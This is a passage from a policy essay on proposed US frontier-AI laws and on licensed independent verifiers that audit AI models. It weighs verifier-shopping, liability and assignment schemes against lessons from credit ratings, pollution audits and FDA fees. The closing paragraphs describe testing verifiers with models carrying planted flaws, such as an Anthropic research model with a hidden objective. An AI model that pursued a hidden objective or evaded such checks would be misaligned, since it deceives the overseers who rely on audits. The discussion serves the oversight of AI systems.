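The bill has changed since July and isn't law. Trahan's office originally said it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version wouldn't override stronger state laws but sets no binding federal safety standards.

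In September 2026, California set up a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), but developers don't have to use one. Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs in a pilot scheme, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This encourages companies to seek verification, but also to choose the IVO most likely to pass them.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI. It expects competing verifiers to improve their methods and wants the government to revoke a verifier's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field". Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a similar system in 2023.

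Scholl expects the verifiers to compete on speed and cost instead, doing the minimum the government demands. He points out that someone who buys a building wants a strict fire inspection because she could lose the building. A business that buys an AI model bears little of the harm the model might do to strangers, so it may prefer a developer whose verifier caused fewer delays and restrictions.

### Which side does the evidence favour?

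Experience with other audits mostly supports Scholl's prediction for verifiers that developers choose and pay. Credit rating agencies had government approval before 2008 and still gave banks inflated ratings. Pollution auditors in Gujarat already worked under many of the conditions Fathom proposes, including competition and the risk of losing their licence. They still passed most violations until researchers changed who assigned, paid and checked them.

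Judging verifiers by real-world outcomes would also be slow. Catastrophes are rare, so even a lenient verifier would probably have a clean record for years, and the government would have little reason to revoke its licence.

The number of clients an auditor has also matters. A large accounting firm audits thousands of companies and can survive losing one. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, as saying that the act focuses on a "handful" of companies. An IVO might therefore have only one or two very large clients and struggle to survive without them. However, if only two IVOs qualified for a licence, a developer that needed their approval would have less power over them than OpenAI and Anthropic now have over evaluators.

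Liability could make verifiers more careful, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Some protection may be justified, because one catastrophe could cost far more than any verifier owns, and few would enter the market if they were liable for all the damages. But complete immunity for carelessness would remove one of the main pressures that keep financial auditors honest.

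Kalkar and colleagues would keep licensing but stop developers from choosing their verifiers. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and an administrator independent of both would assign and pay the verifiers. Drug companies have paid for FDA reviews in a similar way since 1992. They can't choose a more lenient regulator, but the fees came with review deadlines that may have caused other problems. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, a finding the FDA disputed.

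The government could also do the checking itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that outside audits alone aren't enough. Developers would no longer be able to shop for verifiers, but the agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts that developers and evaluators compete for.

An administrator who assigned verifiers could reward good methods with an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's, but nobody can take a second reading of a model's safety to check a verifier's accuracy. As a partial substitute, Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing test cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them, as forensic laboratories do. A licensing body could, for instance, give verifiers models with planted flaws, like the one Anthropic's researchers built with a hidden objective, and send more work to the verifiers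 that found the most flaws.

Such tests would estimate how often a verifier passes an unsound model, which is the figure that readers of a clean report most need. A verifier that missed 4 of 20 planted flaws would have an estimated miss rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%, so the licensing body would need many test cases to rank verifiers fairly. The flaws would also have to be varied and hard to recognise as planted, or verifiers would get good at finding planted flaws without getting better at finding real ones.
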